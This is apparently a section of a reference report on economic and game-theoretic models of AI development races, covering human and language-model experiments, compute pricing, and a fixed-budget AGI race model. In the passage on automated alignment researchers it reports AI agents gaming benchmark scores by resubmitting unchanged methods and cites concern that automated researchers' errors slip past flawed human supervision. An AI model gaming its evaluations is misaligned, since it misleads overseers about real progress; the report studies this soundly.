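In all these models, any developer can race against any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed developers on networks where each races only against its neighbours, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have many links and most have few, unsafe play became less common under almost all conditions, in both short and long races. Unsafe play fell further on networks where a developer's neighbours tend to be linked to each other.

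Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this inequality to influence a whole industry through a few firms. This may apply to the wider market for AI products. The effect may not help much at the frontier, because the leading developers are few and all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

### The game with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race, with the round payoffs from the example above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). Choosing SAFE moved a player forward one step, and choosing UNSAFE moved them one and a half. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, so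 the average length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which it had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and each person's attitude to risk, measured through a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. People chose UNSAFE about 56 percent of the time in both groups. In the 10 percent group, added later, the rate was 64 percent. That difference is about a third of a standard deviation and only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.049$).

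The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern in these analyses is that people respond to their opponents. Among participants who had just played SAFE, the odds of switching to UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played UNSAFE (this reference's conversion of the regression coefficient). The ratio is about 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in the type of regression that the researchers had registered, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. People who began with UNSAFE were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

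The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played SAFE, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing UNSAFE. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in a version that leaves out the first-round choice ($p = 0.113$) or in the registered type of regression ($p = 0.064$). After a participant's own UNSAFE move, the estimate changes direction, with players further ahead slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE again. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions describe associations and don't isolate causes.

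The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that lagging developers cut safety, and the paper's title overstates the result. The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people choose less safely, since every participant had a rival.

The rules create some incentives that a real race may not have. For example, a rival can beat a player who always plays SAFE by half a step if it plays UNSAFE once and SAFE from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the rival's risk of a setback is only 10 percent.

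A player can also expect more points from losing than from fighting for first place. At the same 90 percent maximum risk, two players who always choose UNSAFE expect 6.8 points each. Against a rival who does this, a player who starts with SAFE and then switches to UNSAFE stays half a step behind, never faces the setback and expects 16.6 points (this reference's own arithmetic). Of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han consider, starting with SAFE and then copying the opponent is the only equilibrium at that level of risk, partly because the loser avoids the setback. The loser would not have this protection if a disaster harmed everyone.

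### The game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, UNSAFE made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano chose UNSAFE 54 percent of the time, close to the human average of 56 percent, and three Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

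The models also reacted differently to the maximum risk. The table shows the share of UNSAFE choices in each group. Each language-model cell covers 20 simulated players, and the human figures exclude the first round. The last row shows what Pham and colleagues calculate from the evolutionary model of Fernández Domingos and Han when players respond strongly to payoffs.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
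|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor any model in the table came close to the sharp drop in the last row. To match the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players respond only weakly to payoffs and often switch strategy at random. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closer, playing UNSAFE in nearly every round at low risk and almost never at high risk.

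People differed from each other much more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human participants, but three covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its games fitted no pattern.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the language models chose UNSAFE. In races between three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, leaders chose it 20 percent of the time and the player in last place 33 percent. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, leaders chose it 63 percent of the time and the player in last place 50 percent. Pham and colleagues suspect that players who often choose UNSAFE end up in the lead, a difficulty that also arises in the human data. GPT-5.4-nano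 played about the same way in any position.

The instructions mattered far more. Changing the executive described in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to unsafe play. These comparisons are not equivalent, though, because the models were given instructions on how to play, while the gamble task only measured people's existing attitudes.

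How well the models followed the game is also unclear. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The researchers describe all their results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. A company that lets a model make such decisions could not assume that it would choose as a person would.

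### Speed without a budget

In this game and its experiments, a developer who cuts corners bears most of the risk of disaster it creates, and it may still race. It would have even less reason to be careful where others bear part of the harm.

As in the 2013 model, safety work takes no compute away from capability research. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at speed $s$, regardless of how many chips they have, so the model has no direct counterpart to a hard compute cap. A larger $W$ could represent slower progress, which might turn a short race into a long one where safe play spreads more easily. But this would treat the cap as a delay for everyone and leave the speed advantage of unsafe work unchanged.

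A cap might well change that advantage. If it raised $s$ from 1.5 to 2, the two thresholds for a short race would move from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.50 and 0.83. A race with a disaster risk of 0.8 would then enter the dilemma zone, and one with a risk of 0.4 would move from the dilemma zone to the innovation zone. But the game has no equation linking $s$ to compute, so any such change has to be assumed.

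## Buying compute for safety or performance: the 2023 pricing model

In the repeated game, the speed advantage of unsafe work is a fixed number. Jensen and colleagues built a model in which speed and safety both come from compute, and each developer decides how much compute to buy and how to split it between the two. They asked whether a government or a cloud provider could make the race safer by changing the price of compute. Cloud providers already charge some customers less than others, and Jensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example.

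### Two production functions and a contest

Each developer pays $r$ per unit of compute and divides its purchase into $X_p$ for performance and $X_s$ for safety. These produce performance $p$ and safety $s$:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}.$$

In this model, $s$ is the odds that the developer's system causes no disaster, so it can be any positive number. The probability that the system causes no disaster is $a = s/(1+s)$, which is 90 percent when the odds are 9 to 1.

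The constants $A$ and $B$ measure how productive a developer is at safety and at performance. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how safety and performance respond to compute. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form for performance because neural networks tend to follow it in experiments, and assumed that safety follows a similar law.

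The remaining exponent, $\theta$, is the model's safety tax, which describes how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If $\theta$ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer adds safety compute. The exponent can also be negative, for example if buyers count a system as good only when it is safe, as they might with self-driving cars.

Developer $i$ wins with probability $q_i = p_i / \sum_j p_j$. If all developers have the same $B$ and $\beta$, this is Hirshleifer's ratio form with $m = \beta$. The developer's expected payoff is

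$$u_i = q_i\,\sigma - d_i\,(1-\sigma) - rX_i.$$

The prize is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, $d_i$ is what developer $i$ loses in a disaster, and the last term is what it spends on $X_i$, its compute for both uses together. As before, $\sigma$ is the probability that the race ends safely, which here is the product of all the $a$'s. In a second version, $\sigma$ depends only on the winner's safety.

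### When dearer compute makes a race safer

The main result, Claim 1, concerns identical developers who all pay the same price. Raising the price makes a disaster less likely if and only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

To see why, multiply both kinds of compute by a factor $k$. Safety compute multiplies the odds of safety by $k^{\alpha}$, and performance compute multiplies them by $k^{-\theta\beta}$, which gives

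$$s(kX_s, kX_p) = k^{\alpha - \theta\beta}\, s(X_s, X_p).$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\theta\beta$, more compute of both kinds makes systems safer. If it is smaller, the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes, and everyone is safer with less compute. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but its algebra and its numerical results agree with the version given here.)

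If $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the threshold for $\theta$ is 1. Cutting all compute to a quarter while keeping the shares fixed then multiplies the odds of safety by about 0.71 when $\theta = 0.5$ (an exponent of 0.25) and by about 1.41 when $\theta = 1.5$ (an exponent of −0.25).

Developers don't have to keep their shares fixed, of course. For two identical developers, the conditions for a best choice are, by this reference's own derivation,

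$$rX_s = \alpha\sigma(1-a)\left(\tfrac12 + d\right), \qquad rX_p = \beta\sigma\left[\tfrac14 - \theta(1-a)\left(\tfrac12 + d\right)\right].$$

The left sides are the money spent on each use, and the price does not appear on the right. If the risk stayed the same, a developer facing a fourfold price would spend the same money on each use and get a quarter of the compute. But the risk changes, and developers respond to it. The table shows the result when each system is initially 90 percent safe and a disaster costs each developer half the value of the prize ($d = 0.5$). The figures are also this reference's own calculations.

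| Price of compute rises fourfold | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster before | 19% | 19% |
| Risk after, if shares stay fixed | 25% | 14% |
| Risk after, once developers adjust | 23% | 17% |
| Safety share before and after | 33%, 40% | 50%, 42% |

Developers offset part of the change by putting a larger share into safety when risk has gone up and a smaller share when it has gone down. In the right-hand column, they cut safety compute by 77 percent and performance compute by 70 percent. The race still becomes safer because the systems are less capable.

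The condition is easier to judge by asking how much safety compute a developer needs to keep the odds of safety constant. If it quadruples its performance compute, it must double its safety compute when $\theta = 0.5$ and multiply it by eight when $\theta = 1.5$. Jensen also frames the condition this way in his plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, where he says expensive compute probably helps if safety needs a growing share of compute as systems improve. He calls this a reframing of the familiar case for slowing down AI development.

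Claim 1 applies to a price that developers actually pay. A hard compute cap creates a shadow price, which does not necessarily have the same effect. The scaling formula holds whatever causes the shortage, as long as compute for safety and compute for performance shrink by the same proportion.

### Subsidies for one developer

A government or cloud provider might also favour a single developer. Jensen and colleagues find that, if a disaster harms developers at all, a large enough discount for one of them brings the risk as close to zero as one likes (Claim 2). In their example, one developer's price stays at 1 while the other's falls. Unless $\theta$ is low, however, the race at first becomes more dangerous, and it becomes safe only when the discount is very large.

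The contest formula helps explain this. If a developer's chance of winning is $q$, raising its performance by 1 percent adds roughly $q(1-q)$ percentage points to that chance, which is 0.25 points in an even race, 0.09 when $q$ is 90 percent, and 0.01 when it is 99 percent. A developer that far ahead gains almost nothing from more performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. A modest discount mostly adds compute without creating such a lead. The extra compute is harmful when $\theta$ is high, and the developer that falls slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. According to the summary, a small advantage for one side can be especially bad.

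Claim 2 also seems too broad. By this reference's own reasoning, it fails for $\theta = 0$ when every developer can cause the disaster. The chance that the developer without a discount is safe then depends only on how much safety compute it buys. It pays full price for that compute and would never spend more than it stood to gain, so some risk remains however cheap its rival's compute becomes. With a positive $\theta$ the problem disappears, because a developer that has given up on winning builds a weak system, which is easy to make safe.

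Jensen and colleagues then ask who should receive a modest discount that halves the price. In their example for Claim 3, one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute.

If every system is dangerous and $\theta$ is low, helping the stronger developer is the worse choice, because both developers would otherwise have invested in safety and the wider gap pushes the weaker one to skimp on it. If $\theta$ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety anyway, and helping the stronger developer is better because it reduces the pressure on the leader. At the highest values of $\theta$ in the example, though, the safest policy is to subsidise neither. If only the winner's system is dangerous, helping the stronger developer is better whenever $\theta$ is above −1, which covers nearly every plausible case.

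Whether subsidising the more safety-conscious developer improves safety depends on what "safety-conscious" means. In Claim 4 it means believing that safety is hard to achieve. One developer correctly believes that $A$ is 10, while the other believes it is higher and so spends too little on safety. If only the winner is dangerous, the discount should go to the first developer when the second is very overconfident, but giving it to the second can be safer when the second is only somewhat overconfident.

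An appendix defines safety-consciousness as expecting a larger loss from a disaster. Under this definition, a discount for the less cautious developer is often better, because that developer responds more strongly to competition. If its careful rival gets the discount, the less cautious developer cuts safety to keep up, and the rival's extra safety spending may not make up for this. If the less cautious developer gets the discount, it has less need to cut safety, and the careful developer won't give up much safety to compete.

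These reversals make subsidies hard to use. A regulator would have to know $\theta$, how productive each developer is, and whether losers can cause disasters, and a mistake about any of these could make a discount harmful. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying intuitions from extreme cases to moderate policies. In his summary, Jensen says price changes alone don't look especially promising and that discounts tied to conduct, such as passing a safety audit, would probably work much better. The 2023 model doesn't include such conditions.

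### What the results rest on

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with a formula, so they computed its equilibria numerically. Their program starts from a guess, calculates each developer's best response to the others' last choices, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They accept a claim if it holds at every combination of parameters they test, and they say this isn't a proof. Claim 1 has stronger support than the others because the two conditions above are enough to prove it for two identical developers who buy both kinds of compute, provided $\theta$ is not negative and $\alpha$ is at most 0.5 (this reference's own derivation).

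The model also fixes the number of developers. In reality, a large price increase might drive out small developers, and a large discount for one company might drive out its rivals. Either would change the race more than the adjustments in the table. Jensen and colleagues leave entry and exit to later work and avoid extreme parameter values at which a developer would rather not produce.

The prize is worth 1 regardless of when it is won or how capable the winning system is. Expensive compute makes every system less capable, but developers in the model are indifferent to this because only relative performance decides who wins. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that Claim 2 is not strictly true if developers value advanced AI for its own sake or want it sooner. A company that earns more from a more capable system would keep improving performance even without a rival. Claim 1 would also be affected,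 because a higher compute price would then give developers more reason to sacrifice safety to maintain performance.

All choices happen at once, so developers can't build up technology over time or react to a rival's purchases. The model also leaves out training data, although Jensen and colleagues note that scaling compute without more data is inefficient.

### Does safety research scale with compute?

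Claim 1 depends entirely on three exponents, and only $\beta$ has been measured much. For $\alpha$, Jensen and colleagues admit that there is "far less research" and cite two papers on language assistants, from 2021 and 2022. One finding they use is that helpful and harmless models improve in similar ways as the number of parameters grows. But larger models are also more capable, so this finding is little evidence of how much safer a given system becomes when a company doubles its safety research.

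Later models still rest on assumptions about how compute affects safety research. In Gan's model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety, so doubling that share speeds up overall safety learning by about a fifth. Because Gan makes learning depend on the share of compute rather than the amount, a growing stock of chips speeds up capability research but not safety research. When he makes it depend on the amount instead, the probability of catastrophe at full speed drops from 75 to 59 percent. Gan says his calibration does not validate the returns to safety research.

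Until recently, the question was partly theoretical because safety research depended on people, and chips couldn't easily replace them. Automated researchers, AI agents that propose and run experiments themselves, change this by turning compute into research labour.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, a stand-in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. They measured how much each method closed the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong student trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents closed 97 percent in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about \$18,000 of compute and model access.

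Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten measurable problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and on those the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model access, while the researchers were paid \$150 an hour.

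These are large gains for little money, but the comparisons favour the agents. The human researchers in the second experiment had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Success on a small test problem also may not carry over. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

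Neither experiment measures $\alpha$, which would require giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing the safety of the resulting systems. Both papers instead show that the best score so far, which can never fall, rose with hours of work. The return on extra compute may also depend on how a lab uses it, since the way researchers organised the agents affected the results. Wen and colleagues found that agents given different starting directions did much better than agents left to choose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human-chosen directions, but their agents scored lower on flattery when they couldn't read each other's results (one run per condition).

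More compute also allows more attempts to game the score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky result. Researchers can catch this when they have a good benchmark, but much alignment work has none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI does the research needed to align the next, and humans delegate more of it each time. In Chen and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors through. Extra compute would then increase a lab's confidence in its system faster than it increased the system's safety.

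The same automation also speeds up capability research, and Claim 1 depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, found that Claude Opus 5 made better use of experimental compute when it used more compute to think. There is less such evidence for safety. *Saffron-1* (2025), a paper on making models safer by using more compute while they answer, found very few other studies that had tried this. Labs also give the two kinds of research different amounts of compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, in Anthropic's sample week, safety received 12 percent of the compute for research done by AI itself, double its share of the compute for all of Anthropic's research. When work served both purposes equally, Anthropic counted it as capability research, so the true safety share may be higher.

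There is even less evidence on $\theta$. Methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, which suggests that, for these problems and over this small range, greater capability doesn't make safety much harder. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to show up only when agents work for days at a time. A lab would then need many long, expensive runs to observe these failures, while capability research would still get quick feedback. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. If they are right, $\theta$ would rise as systems become more capable, and cheap compute could make a race more dangerous even if it makes that race safer today.

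## Splitting a fixed budget between speed and safety: the 2026 Chicago model

In the 2023 pricing model, a developer that wants more safety can buy more compute for it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) remove that option in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe ("doom" in the paper) but delays AGI.

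The model comes from a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates economists' papers before peer review. The paper's abstract and an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the economists work, describe the results without formulas. The numerical example below was made for this report. It reproduces the main results, but the economists' model may work differently.

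### A worked example

Suppose firms with equal resources race to build AGI. A firm that builds it safely gains 100, and every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, even one that has left the race. Each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed. The winner's system causes a disaster with a probability equal to the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed, so spending a quarter on speed means a 25 percent risk.

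AGI would take one year on average if the whole industry's resources went to speed, and four years if a quarter did. The arrival date is random, and AGI has the same chance of arriving at every moment until it does. Firms discount future gains and losses at 10 percent a year.

The table shows the equilibrium for different numbers of firms. The industry's total resources stay the same, except in the last column, where every firm has half as much. The fourth column gives the average value of AGI's arrival to each firm, before anyone knows who has won or whether there is a disaster.

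| Firms | Risk of disaster | Average years to AGI | Worth of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk with half the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 | 71 | 17.4% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 | 17 | 22.9% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 27.9% | 3.6 | −16 | 27.2% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 3.4 | −22 | 28.0% |

### More firms, same resources

When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In their example, the share spent on speed rises from 14.5 percent with one firm to 27.9 percent with six.

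A firm weighs what it gets from winning now against what it can expect if the race goes on. A single firm loses only time by waiting, because the prize will still be there. With two equal firms, each has a one-in-two chance of winning later, and with six, each has a one-in-six chance. The more rivals a firm has, the less it can expect from waiting, and the more risk it will accept to win now.

This result applies to a fixed pool, such as the industry's total compute under a cap. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead models the case where each new lab brings its own compute.

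### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level. Firms keep racing even above that level.

In the article by the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the example, the critical number is three. With six firms, each expects to lose 12 from the race after discounting. If all six stopped, none would lose anything. But a firm that stops alone, while the other five carry on as before, expects to lose 20, because it gives up its chance at the prize and would still be hurt by a catastrophe.

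*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a similar result. There, too, every player suffers the loss from a catastrophe, whoever causes it, so this loss cancels out of the comparison that determines when a player moves.

The article suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions of dollars on the technology. The explanation is possible, but their behaviour doesn't establish it, because someone who believed that AGI was worth the risk, or that their own company would build it more safely than its rivals, might act the same way.

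### When a limit on compute makes AGI more dangerous

According to the abstract, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number of firms. The abstract does not give the direction of the change, but the article adds that extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms, because firms can spend more on it alongside capability work. Together, these statements imply that extra resources increase the risk when there are many firms. A tighter limit on compute would therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms and less dangerous in one with many.

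In the example, halving everyone's resources postpones the end of the race. With two firms, AGI's arrival is worth 17 to each, so postponing it makes waiting less attractive, and both take more risk to win. They cut spending on safety by slightly more than half and spending on speed by slightly less than half. With six firms, AGI's arrival is an expected loss, so postponing it makes waiting less bad, and the firms shift resources towards safety. With three firms, the arrival is worth nothing on average, so its timing makes no difference.

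In the Chicago model, whether more expensive compute helps depends on how many firms are racing, while in Jensen and colleagues' model it depends on how safety and performance respond to compute.

Most of these changes are small. With two firms the risk rises from 22.1 to 22.9 percent, and with six it falls from 27.9 to 27.2 percent. The change is large only when there is a single firm. The abstract gives no magnitudes, so a policymaker can't tell from it whether the sign change is large enough to matter.

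The risk here is the chance of doom given that AGI arrives, so a limit that raises it may still lower the chance of a disaster within a given period. With two firms in the example, halving resources lengthens the average wait for AGI from 4.5 to 8.7 years and lowers the chance of a disaster in the first five years from about 15 to 10 percent, although AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. The limit could be worthwhile even with few firms for a government that expects to use the extra years well, for instance to develop better safety methods. The example leaves out such outside progress.

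The critical number depends on how much firms fear a disaster. If each firm lost 50 instead of 100 in a disaster, the critical number in the example would be four instead of three. A regulator therefore can't tell which side of the critical number the industry is on just by counting the leading AI companies. A compute limit might also change the number of firms. If halving the industry's compute drove out four of six firms and left two to share what remained, the risk would fall from 27.9 to 22.9 percent, mostly because there would be fewer firms.

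The example also assumes that risk depends on how a firm divides its resources. If risk depended on the amount of safety work instead, a tighter limit would weaken safety directly. By this reference's own derivation, the limit would then still raise the risk at the point where AGI's arrival is worth nothing to each firm. More firms would have to be in the race before a limit helped, and it might never help. Whether a firm with half the compute, split the same way, is equally safe is therefore a central question for any hard compute cap.

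### Four policies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider four kinds of policy and find that each can improve welfare in some environments.

Merging firms reverses the effect of splitting the pool. In the example, going from six firms to two lowers the risk from 27.9 to 22.1 percent and delays AGI by about a year. Armstrong and colleagues also favoured mergers in 2013. But mergers reduce competition, which Dziuda acknowledges often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

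Merging firms in one country also leaves foreign rivals in the race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* treats the size of the American lead over China as the main influence on how hard the United States races. A merged project that pooled its compute might gain a larger lead and could slow down later without falling behind. But the lead might not grow if China pooled its own resources in response.

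Dziuda says taxing or restricting resources isn't always the answer. She suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. The order matters because, in the example, doubling the resources of six firms raises the risk from 27.9 to 28.5 percent, while doubling those of two firms lowers it from 22.1 to 21.4 percent.

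But the support also speeds up development. Two firms with doubled resources reach AGI in 2.3 years on average, compared with 3.6 years for the original six. A government that wanted both a safer AGI and more time to prepare would have to choose between them.

According to the article, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down as well, and all the firms can end up better off. This doesn't depend on rivals choosing to follow a good example, because a firm facing a slower and safer rival loses less by waiting and so has less reason to take risks.

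In the example with three firms, suppose one commits to cutting its speed share from 25 to 22 percent. Each rival then cuts its share to 24.6 percent, and the risk of disaster falls from 25 to 23.8 percent. The committed firm gains 0.2 and each rival gains 1.6. If the rivals had not reacted, the committed firm would have lost about 0.2, so it benefits from committing only because they slow down.

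One obstacle to such a commitment is that most of the benefit goes to the rivals, so each firm would rather another made it. The other is that the commitment must be binding, because once the rivals have slowed, the committed firm would do best by returning to almost 25 percent. A public promise that it could quietly break would give its rivals little reason to slow down.

A common rule avoids the first obstacle because everyone contributes. If the three firms could agree on one speed share for all, they would choose about 9 percent, and each would expect to gain 10 instead of nothing. Bueno de Mesquita likewise argues that companies that ask for regulation may not be acting only out of concern for the public, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that the heads of several rival companies soon backed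 the Anthropic chief executive's call for a slower pace. Their support fits this explanation, but it also fits the critics' suspicion that large companies want rules that keep others out.

A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. According to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful, and Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

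A public lab can lower the overall risk without making private firms more careful. Suppose one joins the three firms in the example, with the same resources as each of them, and spends only 5 percent of those resources on speed. The overall risk falls from 25 to 23.8 percent because the public lab sometimes wins and is rarely dangerous when it does. But the private firms' speed share rises very slightly, because a public victory leaves them with nothing. If each firm instead received benefits worth 40 from a safe public AGI, for instance through access to the technology, the firms would lower their speed share to 24.5 percent and the risk would fall to 23.3 percent. Whether a public project makes private firms more careful may therefore depend on what they expect to gain if it succeeds.

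This public lab also brings new resources. But under a cap on the industry's total compute, its chips would have to come from the private firms, which would then face a tighter limit. If there are few firms, the tighter limit could make them less careful.

### The assumptions behind the results

The model's results depend on a direct trade-off between speed and safety. If some safety work also makes systems more useful, as Gan noted of frontier research, a firm can do that work without falling behind. The results also depend on a very large reward for being first. If firms that finished later could still earn good profits, a firm would lose less by waiting, and extra rivals would add less pressure.

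A fixed resource pool is a strong assumption for an industry that raises money from investors. A firm that looks fast may attract more capital and buy more chips, so its choice of speed would also affect its budget. A hard compute cap on each developer would make the assumption more realistic, because a firm at the cap could not use extra capital to get more compute.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* classifies the Chicago model, like the 2013 one, as a static game, in which firms decide only once. If firms could respond later to each other's choices, restraint might be easier to sustain than the model suggests. Commitments might also be less credible, since a firm that can revise its plans every month has many chances to break them.

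## How much one lab's restraint achieves: a calibrated three-lab model

The Chicago economists' abstract gives the direction of their results but not the size. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper dated November 2026, gives numbers for a similar race. It models three developers, which Gan calls labs, and compares the safety gained when one slows down alone with the safety gained when a common rule slows all three. In the main scenario, the lone lab achieves about a quarter of the gain from the common rule.

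### From compute to danger

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Over this period, a capability index, $F$, rises from 0 to 1.

Each lab has its own stock of compute, $K$, which doubles every six months whatever the lab does. It divides this compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The safety share stays at 5 percent. The lab chooses the share for capability research, $x$, once and for the whole period, and customers get the rest. Capability then grows at the rate

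$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK(t)}.$$

Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the research compute to double its speed. The term $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models help with the work. A lab that spends half its compute on capability research finishes in 18 months. The first half of the capability index takes about 15 of those months, and the second half takes only 3.

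With these numbers, a lab with research share $x$ finishes after $T$ months, where

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right).$$

Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of compute therefore delays the finish only from 18 to 22.1 months. A slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips, which makes up for part of the delay. (The formula changes if compute stops growing, as a later section explains.)

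Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, $S$, which protects every later model. At each moment, the hazard is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances. The two terms contribute equally in the baseline. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share multiplies both by about 0.36.

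The cumulative hazard $H$ is the total hazard over the whole period, and the catastrophe probability is $1 - e^{-H}$. At full speed $H$ is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent. Three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months, which cover the second half of the capability index.

A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger of the models it already has. If safety knowledge didn't grow, slowing down would only add danger, and no lab in this model would do it.

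### The value of a month

Gan calls the net benefit of delay the value of a month, $V$. It is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when slower research delays the finish by one month. If $H'(x)$ is the hazard added by a small increase in the research share and $\tau(x)$ is the number of months the increase saves, then

$$V(x) = \frac{H'(x)}{\tau(x)}.$$

When labs spend half their compute on research, $V$ is 8.3 percent a month, so one more month lowers $H$ by 0.083. If all three labs took the extra month, the catastrophe probability would fall from 75 to about 73 percent, by this reference's calculation.

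Whether a lab wants the extra month depends on its payoff,

$$U_n = e^{-H_{\text{ind}}}\, e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi p_n + B).$$

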